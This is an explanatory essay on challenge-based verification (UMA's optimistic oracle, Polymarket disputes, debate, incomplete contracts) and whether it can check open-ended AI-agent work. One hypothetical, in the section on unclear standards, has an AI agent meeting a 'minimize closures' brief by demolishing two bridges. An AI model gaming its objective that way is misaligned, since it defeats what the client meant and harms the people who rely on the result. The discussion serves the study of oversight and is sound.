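# Adversarial Verification of Open-Ended Tasks Without Binary Outcomes or Criteria Fixed in Advance

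## Challenge processes and open-ended tasks

A challenge process is a way to decide whether to accept a piece of work without anyone checking all of it. The work is accepted unless somebody challenges it within a set time. The challenger stands to gain money if right and, usually, to lose some if wrong. Blockchain systems use such processes to settle bets on elections and to confirm large batches of transactions. More recent proposals extend them to the work of AI agents, such as writing or auditing code. Much of that work is open-ended, meaning nobody could list the acceptable outputs beforehand. This changes what a challenger has to show and what a judge can sensibly rule.

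### From submission to settlement

The solver is the person or AI system that does the work and is responsible for it. Along with the work, the solver deposits a bond, a sum of money that is slashed (taken away in whole or in part) if a ruling goes against the solver. Submission opens the challenge window, the period in which others can contest the work before it becomes final. A challenger contests the work by pointing to an error, and in most designs must also put up a bond. A judge then rules for one side. The judge may be a panel of jurors, an expert, an AI model, or a crowd of token holders, who own units of the system's currency and vote with them.

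Suppose a solver deposits $1,000 with the translation of a lease, and a reader who knows both languages notices that the translation omits a "not". She deposits $200 to challenge it and quotes the original sentence and its translation. The judge agrees with her, so the solver loses the $1,000, and she gets back her $200 plus a share of the solver's money. If the translation had been correct, she would have lost her $200.

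If nobody objects before the window closes, the work becomes final without a judge reviewing it, and the solver gets the bond back. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes a simple form of this rule, in which someone backs a tentative answer with a stake and gets the stake back if nobody disputes the answer, which then stands. Engineers call such designs "optimistic".

Nearly every case ends without a challenge. UMA, a service that settles questions such as who won an election, resolves 99.8 percent of requests without a vote, according to its documentation. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a higher rate of disputes, about 1.5 percent of proposals. By either figure, the judge sees very few cases, which is why the process needs few resources. This is also a weakness, because the challenge window closes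 in the same way whether ten people checked the work and found nothing or nobody opened the file.

### What an oracle does

Many of these methods come from blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep synchronized. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions are met. In a standard example from the ethereum.org page *Oracles*, Alice bets 20 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on who will become the next US president. The contract can't pay out without the election result, and it has no way to look that up.

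The restriction is deliberate, because thousands of computers run the same contract and must all arrive at the same result. If each one fetched a figure from a website, one might get 3 and another 7, and they would no longer agree on the shared record. An oracle avoids this by writing the outside fact onto the blockchain, where every computer reads the same value.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) points out that an oracle can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is true. A challenge process is one way to address this gap. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can contest it. Most systems that do this at scale are discrete-outcome oracles, which report facts to a contract by choosing from a short list of possible answers, often just yes and no.

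### Two lines of work

Alongside oracles, blockchain engineers developed dispute games for computation. Reitwießner and a colleague at the Truebit project (2017) described a "verification game" that would let Ethereum rely on computations too large for it to run itself. Optimistic rollups such as Arbitrum and Optimism now work on this principle. They process transactions elsewhere and post only the result. *Hollow Victory* (2025) models the dispute game in such a system as a contest between a proposer, who submits a block of transactions, and validators, who may challenge it. Both sides put down deposits. A smart contract settles the dispute by narrowing it to a single step of the computation, which the contract can check itself.

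The other line comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge. In one example, the systems are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point at which the argument ends. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested the idea with human debaters, who argued in free text and quoted evidence. Its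 judges answered in probabilities, so they could report low confidence when they had learned little from a debate. A judge who has to award a bond to one side or the other usually lacks that option.

Debate researchers considered open-ended tasks early on. One example that Irving and colleagues discuss is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (bond buying by central banks), of which the judge would see only the small parts that the debaters chose to reveal. But debate supplies an opponent for every answer in training, whereas a challenge process has to attract one with money. Blockchain designs can attract strangers and hold them to deadlines, but those strangers have mostly been asked to contest either a choice from a list or a computation with one right result.

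*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), a protocol paper from the company Operator Labs, considers how a challenge process could go beyond discrete outcomes. Shi and Joo say UMA's approach suits claims with a discrete set of possible outcomes but reaches its limit as tasks become "more ambiguous and temporally extended". Their protocol, which is meant to cover "arbitrary tasks", keeps the bonds and the window and also lets people challenge the ruling of the judge, whom they call the "verifier".

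The paper offers a design and an argument for it, but no experiment. Its deployment section also narrows the scope by requiring operators to admit only "tractably falsifiable tasks", those in which someone can demonstrate an error without excessive effort or expense. The promise about arbitrary tasks therefore applies only to open-ended work that meets this condition, and the paper does not estimate how much of it does.

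### Three properties of a task

Discussions of open-ended work tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone can list the possible outputs, whether the criteria for success are settled before the work begins (ex ante clarity), and when the evidence arrives. Shi and Joo do this when they speak of dispensing with "*ex ante* clarity or binary outcomes" for tasks that are also long. A task can be difficult in one of these respects without being difficult in the other two.

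A mathematical proof can be any length and use any method, so there is no list of possible answers to choose from. But the criteria are clear before the mathematician starts, since every step must follow from what came before, and a competent reader can begin checking the proof the day it arrives. Similarly, the result of a computation on a rollup is one of astronomically many possible strings of digits, but the program and the input determine which string is right.

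A challenge process can work without a list of possible outcomes, but a successful challenge then doesn't supply a replacement answer. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* describes an oracle in which a person who disputes an answer stakes money on a different outcome from the list, so a successful dispute both removes the wrong answer and replaces it. But someone who finds a hole in a proof has no other proof to offer, so the client is left with nothing, or with a flawed proof that may need only a small repair.

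Whether the mayor apologised in yesterday's speech is a question with two possible answers, and all the evidence is in the transcript. People who have read every word of it can still disagree about whether "I regret that residents were upset" is an apology, because they can understand the word "apologised" differently.

Even computing tasks can lack clear criteria. Allen and colleagues describe how two honest runs of the same AI model on different chips can give slightly different numbers, because the chips add and round in a different order. A dispute game that requires identical results would then penalize an honest solver. A system called TAO restores a clear criterion by committing in advance to how far the result of each operation may deviate. Clients who hire an AI agent seldom write down anything so exact. According to *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of AI coding agents,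 the agreement between the user and the agent is implicit in most current practice, and its terms have to be pieced together from the prompt, the agent's permissions and the code reviewers' habits.

A question about who will win next year's election has a short list of answers and criteria that most people would accept. Only the evidence is missing, so the oracle can wait for it. On UMA, people propose an answer once events have met the criteria in the request, so the challenge window opens after the election. This works because the contract uses the answer only to pay out the bets. Waiting is much less useful to a client who has to act on the work before its results are known.

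How late the evidence arrives is also different from how long the task takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of tasks that a person or an AI system might delegate, and it separates duration, verifiability and subjectivity. Duration there means the time it takes to carry out the task. An election forecast may take a minute to write, but it may be a year before anyone can check it against the result. A proof may take ten years to find and only a month to check. The term "temporally extended task" covers both tasks that take a long time and tasks whose evidence arrives late, but only late evidence prevents a challenger from making the case before the challenge window closes.

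Verifiability, in the same list, is the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome. Formal proofs score high and open-ended research scores low. This is a reasonable overall measure, but it doesn't show why a task scores low. A research report may be hard to check because nobody agreed on what would count as a finding, or because a replication would take three years. Better instructions would help with the first problem but wouldn't make the replication any faster.

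One response is to divide such tasks before delegating them. *DelegateEval* (2026) takes up an idea from Tomašev and colleagues called "contract-first decomposition", in which the client keeps splitting the task until an agreed method, such as an automated test or a formal proof, can check each part. This should work well when the quality of the whole depends almost entirely on the quality of each part, but less well when the parts depend on one another, as in the plan below.

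### A plan for 40 bridges

A town pays an AI agent to write a five-year maintenance plan for its 40 bridges. In its brief, the town asks for a plan that "keeps closures to a minimum". As the solver, the agent deposits a bond. The town publishes the plan and opens a challenge window of a few weeks.

This task has none of the three advantages. Assigning each bridge to one of the five years allows 5<sup>40</sup> schedules, about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup>, even without counting the choice of repair methods. The brief does not specify whether to count closures, days of closure or delayed drivers, or how much extra the town would pay to have fewer of them. It will also take five years to see which closures occur.

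A resident compares the plan with the public inspection reports. The report for one bridge gives a load rating (the weight of the heaviest vehicle that may cross) of 18 tonnes, but the plan lists 28. She files a challenge over the wrong figure and asks for the agent's bond, although she has not worked out whether the correct figure would have changed the schedule.

Another resident notices that the plan covers 39 bridges but leaves out a footbridge in the park. The brief contained the phrase "the town's bridges" but didn't define "bridges", and the agent took it to mean structures that carry vehicles. The resident, who crosses the footbridge every morning, says that any sensible reader would have included it.

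A town plans to close its two river crossings for repairs in successive summers. A retired engineer objects to the order of the work. She thinks the town should first strengthen a bridge on the ring road to carry the diverted traffic, and she expects this to save a season of diversions. Her case depends on traffic forecasts, how fast the steel is corroding and what contractors will charge. Another engineer with the same figures prefers the plan as it stands.

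Nobody files a challenge about year four during the window, because nothing has gone wrong yet. When year four comes, cracks appear in a bridge that the plan had left until year five, and the town closes it for eleven weeks. By then the agent has long had its bond back. The agent may have planned carelessly for that bridge, or the winter may have been unusually hard, and the town can't tell which from the closure alone.

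## How UMA settles claims and where it runs into trouble

UMA's questions are supposed to have a short list of answers, settled criteria and early evidence, all of which the town's bridge plan lacked. People still dispute the answers, sometimes with tens of millions of dollars at stake.

UMA's best-known user is Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy Yes or No shares on whether an event will happen. Once the outcome is settled, each winning share pays one dollar and each losing share pays nothing, so a Yes price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20 percent. Polymarket writes the questions and their rules but mostly relies on UMA to decide the answers.

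### From a proposed answer to a vote

Once an event is over, a proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750 on Polymarket. Anyone who disagrees then has two hours to dispute the answer by putting up the same amount. UMA's other customers choose their own dispute windows, which currently range from two hours to two days, according to UMA's *FAQs*.

A disputer who wins receives half of the proposer's bond. With bonds of $750, a disputer gains $375 or loses $750, so someone with no other interest in the market should dispute only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Traders who hold shares have more to gain, because the ruling also determines what their shares pay.

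The first dispute on a Polymarket question cancels the proposed answer and opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new two-hour window for disputes. If someone disputes the second answer too, the holders of UMA's token decide. They have 24 to 48 hours to post and read evidence on Discord before a vote that takes about 48 hours.

Token holders vote through the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), the contract that counts their votes. They must first stake their tokens by locking them in the contract, and their votes count in proportion to their stake. In the first 24 hours, each voter submits a hash, a code that commits her to an answer without showing it. In the next 24 hours she reveals the answer, which counts only if it matches the hash. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, this commit-reveal procedure stops people from seeing how others have voted, so each holder has to vote independently.

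UMA (2024) lists five ballot options in a guide for voters: yes, no, unknown or 50/50, too early, and a custom answer. A 50/50 ruling pays half a dollar for each Yes or No share. "Too early" is for an answer that was premature when proposed. If someone proposes five minutes before the end of the Super Bowl that the Eagles have won, the right vote is "too early" even if the Eagles go on to win.

A voter who picks a losing answer, or misses the vote, loses 0.1 percent of her stake. For a round with several votes, UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the loss as the stake times the number of wrong or missed votes times 0.001, so a voter with 10,000 tokens staked and two missed votes loses 20 tokens. The lost tokens go to the voters on the winning side in proportion to their stakes. If 70 percent of the stake backed the winning answer, each winner gains about 0.04 percent of her stake. The 2024 guide gave the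 penalty as 0.05 percent, but UMA's current documentation gives 0.1.

A vote counts only if at least 5 million tokens take part and at least 65 percent of all staked tokens back the same answer. In practice, the 65 percent rule is the one that matters, because when more than about 7.7 million tokens are staked, any answer that meets it also clears the 5 million minimum. For comparison, UMA reported that 18 to 20 million tokens voted on average before it rebuilt the DVM in 2023.

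A vote that misses either threshold "rolls" into the next round. After four rolls it can be deleted, a rule that UMA introduced so that voters could get rid of spam by ignoring it. Under the 65 percent rule, holders of slightly more than 35 percent of the stake can block any answer by voting for a different one or by not voting.

### Why a short list helps voters agree

The DVM pays voters for matching the answer that most of the stake chose, because it has no way to check which answer is true. Each voter therefore has to predict how the others will vote. UMA relies on a Schelling point, the answer people choose when each tries to match the others without talking to them. If the question is who won the Super Bowl, every voter knows the winner and expects the rest to know it too, so voting for the true answer is safest.

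Votes are more likely to reach the 65 percent threshold when voters choose from a short list, because only identical answers count together. Suppose the question is whether hackers broke into a company, and voters can write any answer. One writes "yes", another "yes, but only a test server", and a third "partly". They may all believe the same thing happened, but their votes are split among three answers and none reaches 65 percent. If the ballot offers only yes and no, most of these voters will probably choose yes.

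The format of UMA's answers does not seem to be what limits the questions it can settle. Shi and Joo describe UMA as suited to a discrete set of outcomes, but its voters can also enter a custom answer, although the 2024 guide says they do so "rarely". The DVM can also rule on numbers, such as the price of a cryptocurrency. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes a contract that goes further, sending UMA a single request about a game and using the result to settle several markets, each with its own winning condition.

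For short facts, UMA's ability to settle a claim depends on whether voters agree, much more than on the format of the answer. A final score of 3–1 is not one of the four standard answers, but everyone who watched the game would enter the same score. Some of the worst disputes on Polymarket, by contrast, have been about yes-or-no questions. UMA itself describes the data it handles as "intersubjective", meaning that people can verify it publicly and that informed observers widely agree about it.

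The short list of allowed answers matters more for long outputs. If UMA asked its voters to write the correct maintenance plan for 40 bridges, no two ballots would match. It could instead ask whether a given plan "keeps closures to a minimum", which voters could answer from the list. But they would have to agree on what that phrase requires, and the list doesn't help them do that.

The penalty also encourages voters to follow the expected majority when they disagree about what a word means. A voter who has read the rules closely and thinks the answer is no does better by voting yes if she expects 70 percent of the stake to vote yes. UMA accepts that the penalty discourages dissent, since it exempts votes on its own governance from the penalty for wrong answers so that holders can express "their personal opinions". A voter's opinion will nearly always match her forecast of the other votes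 when the dispute is over a plain fact, but the two often differ when it is over the meaning of a word, and she is then paid for voting with her forecast.

Voters' ballots are secret until the reveal, but voters argue about the cases on Discord beforehand. This helps them find evidence they would have missed on their own. It also lets a few confident regulars establish which answer everyone expects. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a collection of past interpretations, a small group of UMA community members had disproportionate influence over how questions were read before July 2025. That July, Polymarket publicly called for a more open process.

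### How often people dispute an answer

The most detailed count comes from *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a study from the research department of Devnull, a company in Dubai. Nechepurenko used blockchain records to reconstruct what happened to 185,550 Polymarket questions through November 2025. Because a dispute can restart a question, he tracked each request to UMA separately and matched it to its question only by exact identifiers, not by time or title. He recorded questions still open at the cutoff as unfinished rather than failed.

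The records contain 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, or 1.0 percent of proposals. Of these disputes, 1,403 led to a new request, as intended under Polymarket's two-round procedure. Only 253 disputes came in a second or later round.

This largely explains why published dispute rates differ so much. A Polymarket spokeswoman says 0.2 percent of contracts trigger a UMA vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from 2026. That is close to Nechepurenko's figure for later-round disputes and far below his figure for all disputes.

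| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* | Disputes | Proposals | about 1.5% |
| Nechepurenko | Disputes | Proposals | 1.0% |
| Nechepurenko | Disputes in a second or later round | Proposals | 0.16% |
| Polymarket's spokeswoman, in Mint | Contracts that trigger a UMA vote | Contracts | 0.2% |
| UMA's documentation | Requests that need a vote | Requests | 0.2% |

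Even "triggers a vote" is ambiguous. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains that a request disputed in the first round still reaches the token holders eventually, but the market is settled by the replacement request, not by their ruling on the original. The 0.2 percent figure probably counts only votes that decide a market. The gap between 1.0 and 1.5 percent is harder to explain, and may come from the choice of period or markets.

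Polymarket's denominator could also make disputes look rarer than they are. Polymarket settles some markets automatically based on price movements, with no opportunity for a dispute. If the company counts these among its contracts, the dispute rate for questions that UMA settles must be higher than 0.2 percent. All of these rates also give a market with $500 in bets the same weight as one with $50 million.

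Nechepurenko also compared first proposals with final results on Polymarket's newest route at the time. From September to November 2025, they matched in 99.8 to 99.9 percent of settled cases. He rightly warns against reading this as an accuracy rate. An undisputed answer becomes the final result, so the two match whether or not the answer is true. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check a sample of undisputed answers against what actually happened.

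Proposing is much more concentrated than disputing. In November 2025 a single blockchain address submitted 45 percent of the 27,378 proposals on this route, and the top five submitted 71 percent. The 64 disputes that month came from 39 addresses, and the busiest filed an eighth of them. One person can control several addresses, but a few regular operators seem to propose most of the answers, while many occasional participants dispute them.

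Disputes delay settlement by days. Once a window closed without a dispute, the median time until UMA recorded the result was 1.4 to 10 minutes, depending on the contract version. When someone disputed an answer in a later round, the median time until UMA recorded a result was 2.8 to 3.7 days. Polymarket tells its users to expect a disputed market to take four to six days overall.

### What the disputes are about

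Blockchain records show that someone disputed an answer, but not why. Nechepurenko couldn't tell whether a question had restarted because the answer was wrong or because it was premature, and he had no dates for when the evidence became public. So nobody can use these records to count how many disputes were about facts and how many were about wording. Press reports describe individual cases better, but they tend to cover the large and strange ones.

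Garrick Wilhelm of British Columbia bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. Mint reports that some traders argued this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, while Wilhelm read the rules and concluded that it didn't. Both sides agreed that a truce had been reached and when, but they disagreed about whether the wording allowed an agreement with a government to count as one with an armed group in its country.

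The same thing happened with a question about Polymarket itself. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform by year-end. In November it opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this made it "live". The facts and the date were again clear enough, but the question went to a vote over that one word. Polymarket was in an awkward position because it can clarify its markets' rules and was also the subject of the bet.

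As with the mayor's apology, these cases needed a decision about which reading to apply, and more evidence would not have settled them. The vote provided that decision, but only after the traders had placed their bets, some of them on the other reading.

#### Disputes about dates

UMA says that people often dispute answers for being proposed too early. These disputes are usually easy to settle, because every proposal has a timestamp that voters can compare with the time of the event.

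A much harder case was a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Polymarket held that the answer was no, because nobody had confirmed a sale before the deadline. After traders disputed two proposed answers, the question went to UMA's token holders.

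By then it was clear that the sale had happened and when it was made and disclosed, but the traders disagreed about which date counted under the rules. A reasonable argument for the disclosure date is that if a hidden sale could still count, it would never be entirely safe to resolve such a market as "No", since a sale might come to light months later. On the other hand, the question was whether Strategy would sell, not whether it would announce a sale, and the company's filing appeared just one day after the deadline.

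Either rule would have worked if traders had known it from the start. They were angry because Polymarket added a note excluding later confirmations only after the conflict had arisen, when most of the $80 million had already been traded. Polymarket's documentation allows such "additional context" as long as it doesn't change the fundamental intent of the question, but the two sides disagreed about what that intent had been.

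Clarifications are uncommon, and few come late. Nechepurenko found that question creators issued 1,549 of them, affecting 1,350 of the 185,550 questions. He compared the timing of each clarification with the rounds of its question. In 83 percent of these comparisons, the clarification came after the request to UMA but before the first proposed answer, and in about 13 percent it came after that answer. Even the earlier clarifications could have surprised traders, because trading usually begins long before anyone proposes an answer.

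Dates matter so much on Polymarket partly because it often lists the same event with several deadlines. It listed 63 deadlines for "US strikes Iran by...?" in 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls such a set a deadline ladder and uses it to separate whether an event will happen from when it will happen, since a single price combines the two.

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a Yes share on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders therefore put the probability of a strike by the end of the year at 0.75, and the probability that such a strike would come by 28 February at 0.20 / 0.75, or about 0.27. The probability for any earlier deadline is the probability that a strike happens by the end of the year (the "whether" part) multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it comes by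 that deadline (the "when" part).

Fan and colleagues score such forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which turns the product into a sum. If 28 February had been the first deadline on the ladder, the surprise from the strike would have been log<sub>2</sub>(1 / 0.20), or 2.3 bits. About 0.4 bits would have come from whether a strike would happen and 1.9 from when, because the traders had been fairly confident that a strike would come but much less confident that it would come that week.

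The same pattern held across 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, where only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before the first report of an event, prices had correctly predicted 56 percent of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, but all 51 scheduled central bank decisions. Fan and colleagues also warn that accuracy rates can overstate how well a market predicts events. On Polymarket, 74 percent of settled yes-or-no questions resolved "No", and a low price counts as correct on all of them, even if the market missed most of the events that did occur.

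A lot of money in a dispute can therefore depend on a date that traders are poor at predicting. Of the 25 Iran markets open a week before the strike, 7 had deadlines before it and resolved "No", while the other 18 resolved "Yes". A dispute over the date affects only markets whose deadlines fall between the two candidate dates. If there had been a second Strategy market with a deadline of 30 June, it would have resolved "Yes" on either reading.

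Fan and colleagues had to date each event themselves, and they used the first web report that satisfied the market's rules. This reproduced Polymarket's results in 98 percent of the markets they checked, which is some evidence that the date of the first report is a workable standard for most events. But they included only events that a single report could settle, and they dropped 48 of those 256 because their searches gave dates too far apart or the date conflicted with the market. The dropped events are the kind that people would dispute.

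#### When none of the answers fits

Suppose a market lists ten candidates for a prize, and its contract allows only one to be marked as the winner. The jury then announces two joint winners. Nobody disputes who won, when they won, or what "winner" means, but the ballot has no option for two winners. Marking one as the winner means marking the other as a loser, and a 50/50 ruling on "Did she win?" pays only half for something that definitely happened.

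Here the data format is the problem. The voters agree and would be willing to write "both" as a custom answer, but this helps only if the contract that makes the payments can process it. This kind of dispute is also the easiest to prevent, because the person writing the rules can add a line about ties, whereas no single line would have settled every possible argument about what "live" means.

### Who votes

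The Wall Street Journal compared UMA's voting records with Polymarket accounts. Over one year, it linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome she was voting on. UMA's rules don't prohibit this. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

These numbers are evidence of an opportunity for abuse, but the reported findings don't include a case in which voters with bets changed a result. A voter with a few tokens and a small bet can hardly affect anything. But most voters are anonymous, so the Journal could count only the links it found, and the true share of voters with bets may be higher.

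The penalty for a wrong vote is too small to deter a voter with a large bet. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $100,000 and holds Yes shares that will pay $5,000 if the answer is yes. Voting yes against her own reading of the rules costs her about $100 if she loses. The risk is worthwhile if her vote raises the chance of a "Yes" ruling by more than about two percentage points. Most voters' votes won't raise it that much, but a vote from one of the ten largest might. If those ten voted together, they could probably also block an answer. A vote needs a turnout of at least 65 percent of the stake to pass, so wallets that cast half of the votes hold about a third of the stake or more. Blocking an answer takes 35 percent.

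UMA's main defence is the value of its token. If voters passed a false answer, people would stop trusting the system and the token would lose most of its value, so the attackers would lose more than they had gained. Voters have to wait seven days to withdraw their stake, which makes it hard for them to sell before the price falls. An attacker would need 65 percent of the staked tokens, which is less than the 65 percent of all tokens that UMA states. If 20 million tokens are staked, bribing the holders of 13 million is enough. An outsider who can't bribe anyone would have to stake about 37 million new tokens to hold 65 percent of the enlarged total.

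This defence is convincing when a ruling is obviously false, such as one that names the wrong winner of the Super Bowl, but much weaker when the wording of the question is ambiguous. If half the traders think that a launch for testers makes a platform "live", many people will find either ruling defensible, so neither should make the token's price collapse. The deterrent is weakest in the disputes where voters have most room to follow their own interests.

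The workload may also affect how carefully people vote. If 300 disputes were nearly a fifth of the total, voters faced at least 1,500 that year, or about four a day. UMA originally set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote would lose about as much as she earned in staking rewards, which it expected to be around 30 percent a year. Penalties would match those rewards at roughly 300 votes a year. At 1,500 votes, a holder who missed them all would lose more than three-quarters of her stake. The penalty is the same for a missed vote as for a wrong one, so a busy voter who hasn't read the case does better to follow the apparent majority than to abstain.

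Both companies defended the system. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from "a small number of traders who lost money on their bets". Polymarket's spokeswoman said UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework rather than giving it to a single decision maker. But Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, told an audience at Harvard Business School in March that the process was "messy" and that improvements were coming.

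Fry is probably right that many complaints come from people who lost, but this doesn't count for much, since the winners of a bad ruling have no reason to complain. The evidence he asks for would also be hard to find, because a biased vote looks just like an honest one when the wording is unclear and the voter is anonymous. Anonymity would also make it hard to enforce a rule against voting on one's own bets, since anyone can hold tokens in one wallet and shares in another.

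Nic Carter, a founding partner of the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, argued in the same report that Polymarket should decide disputes itself, as Kalshi and most other prediction markets do. Traders would then know whom to blame for a bad decision, but they would have to trust a company that wrote the question and may prefer one reading of it.

### How Polymarket resolves markets now

Polymarket's documentation in November 2026 describes two ways to resolve markets. Markets on whether a price will go up or down over a fixed period use averages from Chainlink, a service that supplies price data to blockchains. They resolve "Up" if the average at the end is equal to or above the one at the start, and "Down" otherwise. The same prices always give the same result, so there is nothing to dispute. Other prediction markets go through UMA, with the $750 bond, the two-hour window and the second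 round before a vote.

UMA has restricted who can propose an answer, although the documentation also says that anyone can. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes the change, which came with a new "managed" version of the oracle that can limit proposals on each request to a list of approved addresses. Nechepurenko noticed the contradiction but could not establish which past requests had used the restriction. Polymarket says anyone can still dispute a proposal.

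Polymarket was also planning a larger change, a rebuilt system called V2. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported in October that Polymarket was running test markets on V2 and planned to use it for all new markets from a tentative date of 2 November. V2 includes an "OracleAggregator", which can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources.

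UMA's part of V2 is a contract called OOReporter, which OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026. Polymarket registers a question with its rules. UMA's automated system then opens the request and sets the bond and the length of the window. A proposer answers it, and anyone can dispute the answer as before. The first dispute still produces a replacement request. If nobody disputes, an approved "resolver" must settle the request before the market can use the answer.

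The auditors assumed that everyone with such a special role is honest and competent. They found no critical or high-severity problems, and UMA fixed all eight medium-severity ones. They also noted that the contract doesn't limit how long a question can remain open. If the answer keeps coming back as "too early", or the resolver never acts, the market could stay unresolved indefinitely. Polymarket's administrators can separately enter a result themselves.

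The contract adds each clarification to a permanent history but leaves the registered rules unchanged. The auditors assumed that voters would still take new clarifications into account immediately. A voter in a case like Strategy's would therefore have to decide how much weight to give a later clarification relative to the original rules.

By late November 2026, Polymarket's changelog for developers listed V2 support for two programming languages and estimated settlement times for both "v2 oracle" questions and the older kind of UMA proposal. These entries show that Polymarket was preparing its users for V2, but they don't confirm that all new markets had moved to it on 2 November. The changelog also mentions answers that remain under "extended review" after their challenge window has ended, for which Polymarket gives no estimated settlement time.

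## Setting the standard after the work is done

Polymarket publishes its rules before trading begins, and arguments about what they mean come later. Shi and Joo would make this the normal order for all kinds of work. In their protocol, a judge decides what the client's objective required, but only if someone challenges the result.

The alternative is ex ante clarity. A task has it if, before the solver starts, there is a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs in every case. The solver, the challengers and the judge must all read the test in the same way, and it must depend only on facts that the judge will be able to establish. Those facts can still be unknown when the solver starts, as the result of an election is before the vote. The criterion "keeps closures to a minimum" fails because nobody could apply it even with a full list of the closures. Hardly any task meets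 this definition for every possible output, so in practice clarity is a matter of degree.

### Why a standard can be unclear

The town's brief for its bridge plan could fall short in five ways, which need different remedies.

Some words are ambiguous. A bridge "closure" could mean that nobody can cross or that one lane is out of use. The town can fix this by choosing one meaning.

Other words have a single sense but a vague boundary. A 20-metre span over a river is a bridge and a drainpipe under a road isn't, but people will disagree about a wide culvert. Requiring a minimum span of two metres would settle the disagreement, although 1.9 metres would be just as sensible.

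An agent might also do something nobody foresaw, such as reducing bridge closures by demolishing two little-used bridges, which can then no longer close. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give an example from trade. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

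If the town asks for railings that suit its old centre, two residents can agree on every fact about the railings and still disagree about whether they suit it, because that is a matter of taste. The town could define "suit" as "cast iron, painted green", which is easy to check, but the check would no longer test whether the railings suit the centre. The town could instead let a named architect's taste decide, but then a challenger couldn't point to an error and could only predict what the architect will like.

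Finally, both sides may know a fact that neither can prove to an outsider, which economists call observable but not verifiable. A town engineer who spends a month working with a consultant may know that the consultant is barely trying. The consultant knows it too, but the engineer can't prove it in court. Outside challengers can't help, because they weren't there. An AI agent's logs could make some of these facts provable, though a record that the agent opened an inspection report doesn't prove that it took the report into account.

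### Incomplete contracts

Unprovable facts are central to the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which Shi and Joo trace to a 1988 paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A complete contract would specify, in terms a court could enforce, what each party gets for every action in every situation. Hart and Moore studied a buyer and a seller who both learn what their trade is worth but can't prove it to a court. Since their contract can't depend on that value, they may have to renegotiate.

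The prospect of bargaining affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a supplier could spend $60 adapting a machine to a buyer's factory, which would make it worth $100 more to the buyer. If the supplier expects to get only half of that $100, it won't adapt the machine, because it would lose $10, even though the two together would gain $40.

When the contract doesn't cover a situation, it therefore matters who decides. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the theory, authority should go to the party whose unprovable decisions affect joint profit more. A challenge process gives that authority to a judge who has no share in the profit. This protects the solver from a client who wants to renegotiate, but the judge usually knows less than either party.

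In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) questioned whether failing to foresee events should matter at all. People who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast what those events will be worth to them. A town and a contractor may not know which repair methods will exist in ten years, but they may expect one to save $90,000 and another $40,000. They can agree now to use whichever method saves more and split the saving, then name the method when the time comes. Each might lie about the savings, but economists have designed games of claims and proposals in which neither side gains by lying if the other is truthful.

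Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, such a contract works as well as one that describes every event in advance. The parties must be able to put probabilities on their future payoffs, and both must learn what happened. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, although in the usual models slight risk aversion can replace this condition. Finally, the best contract must satisfy "welfare neutrality", which means it gives the parties the same payoffs in any two situations that differ only in ways that don't affect their preferences.

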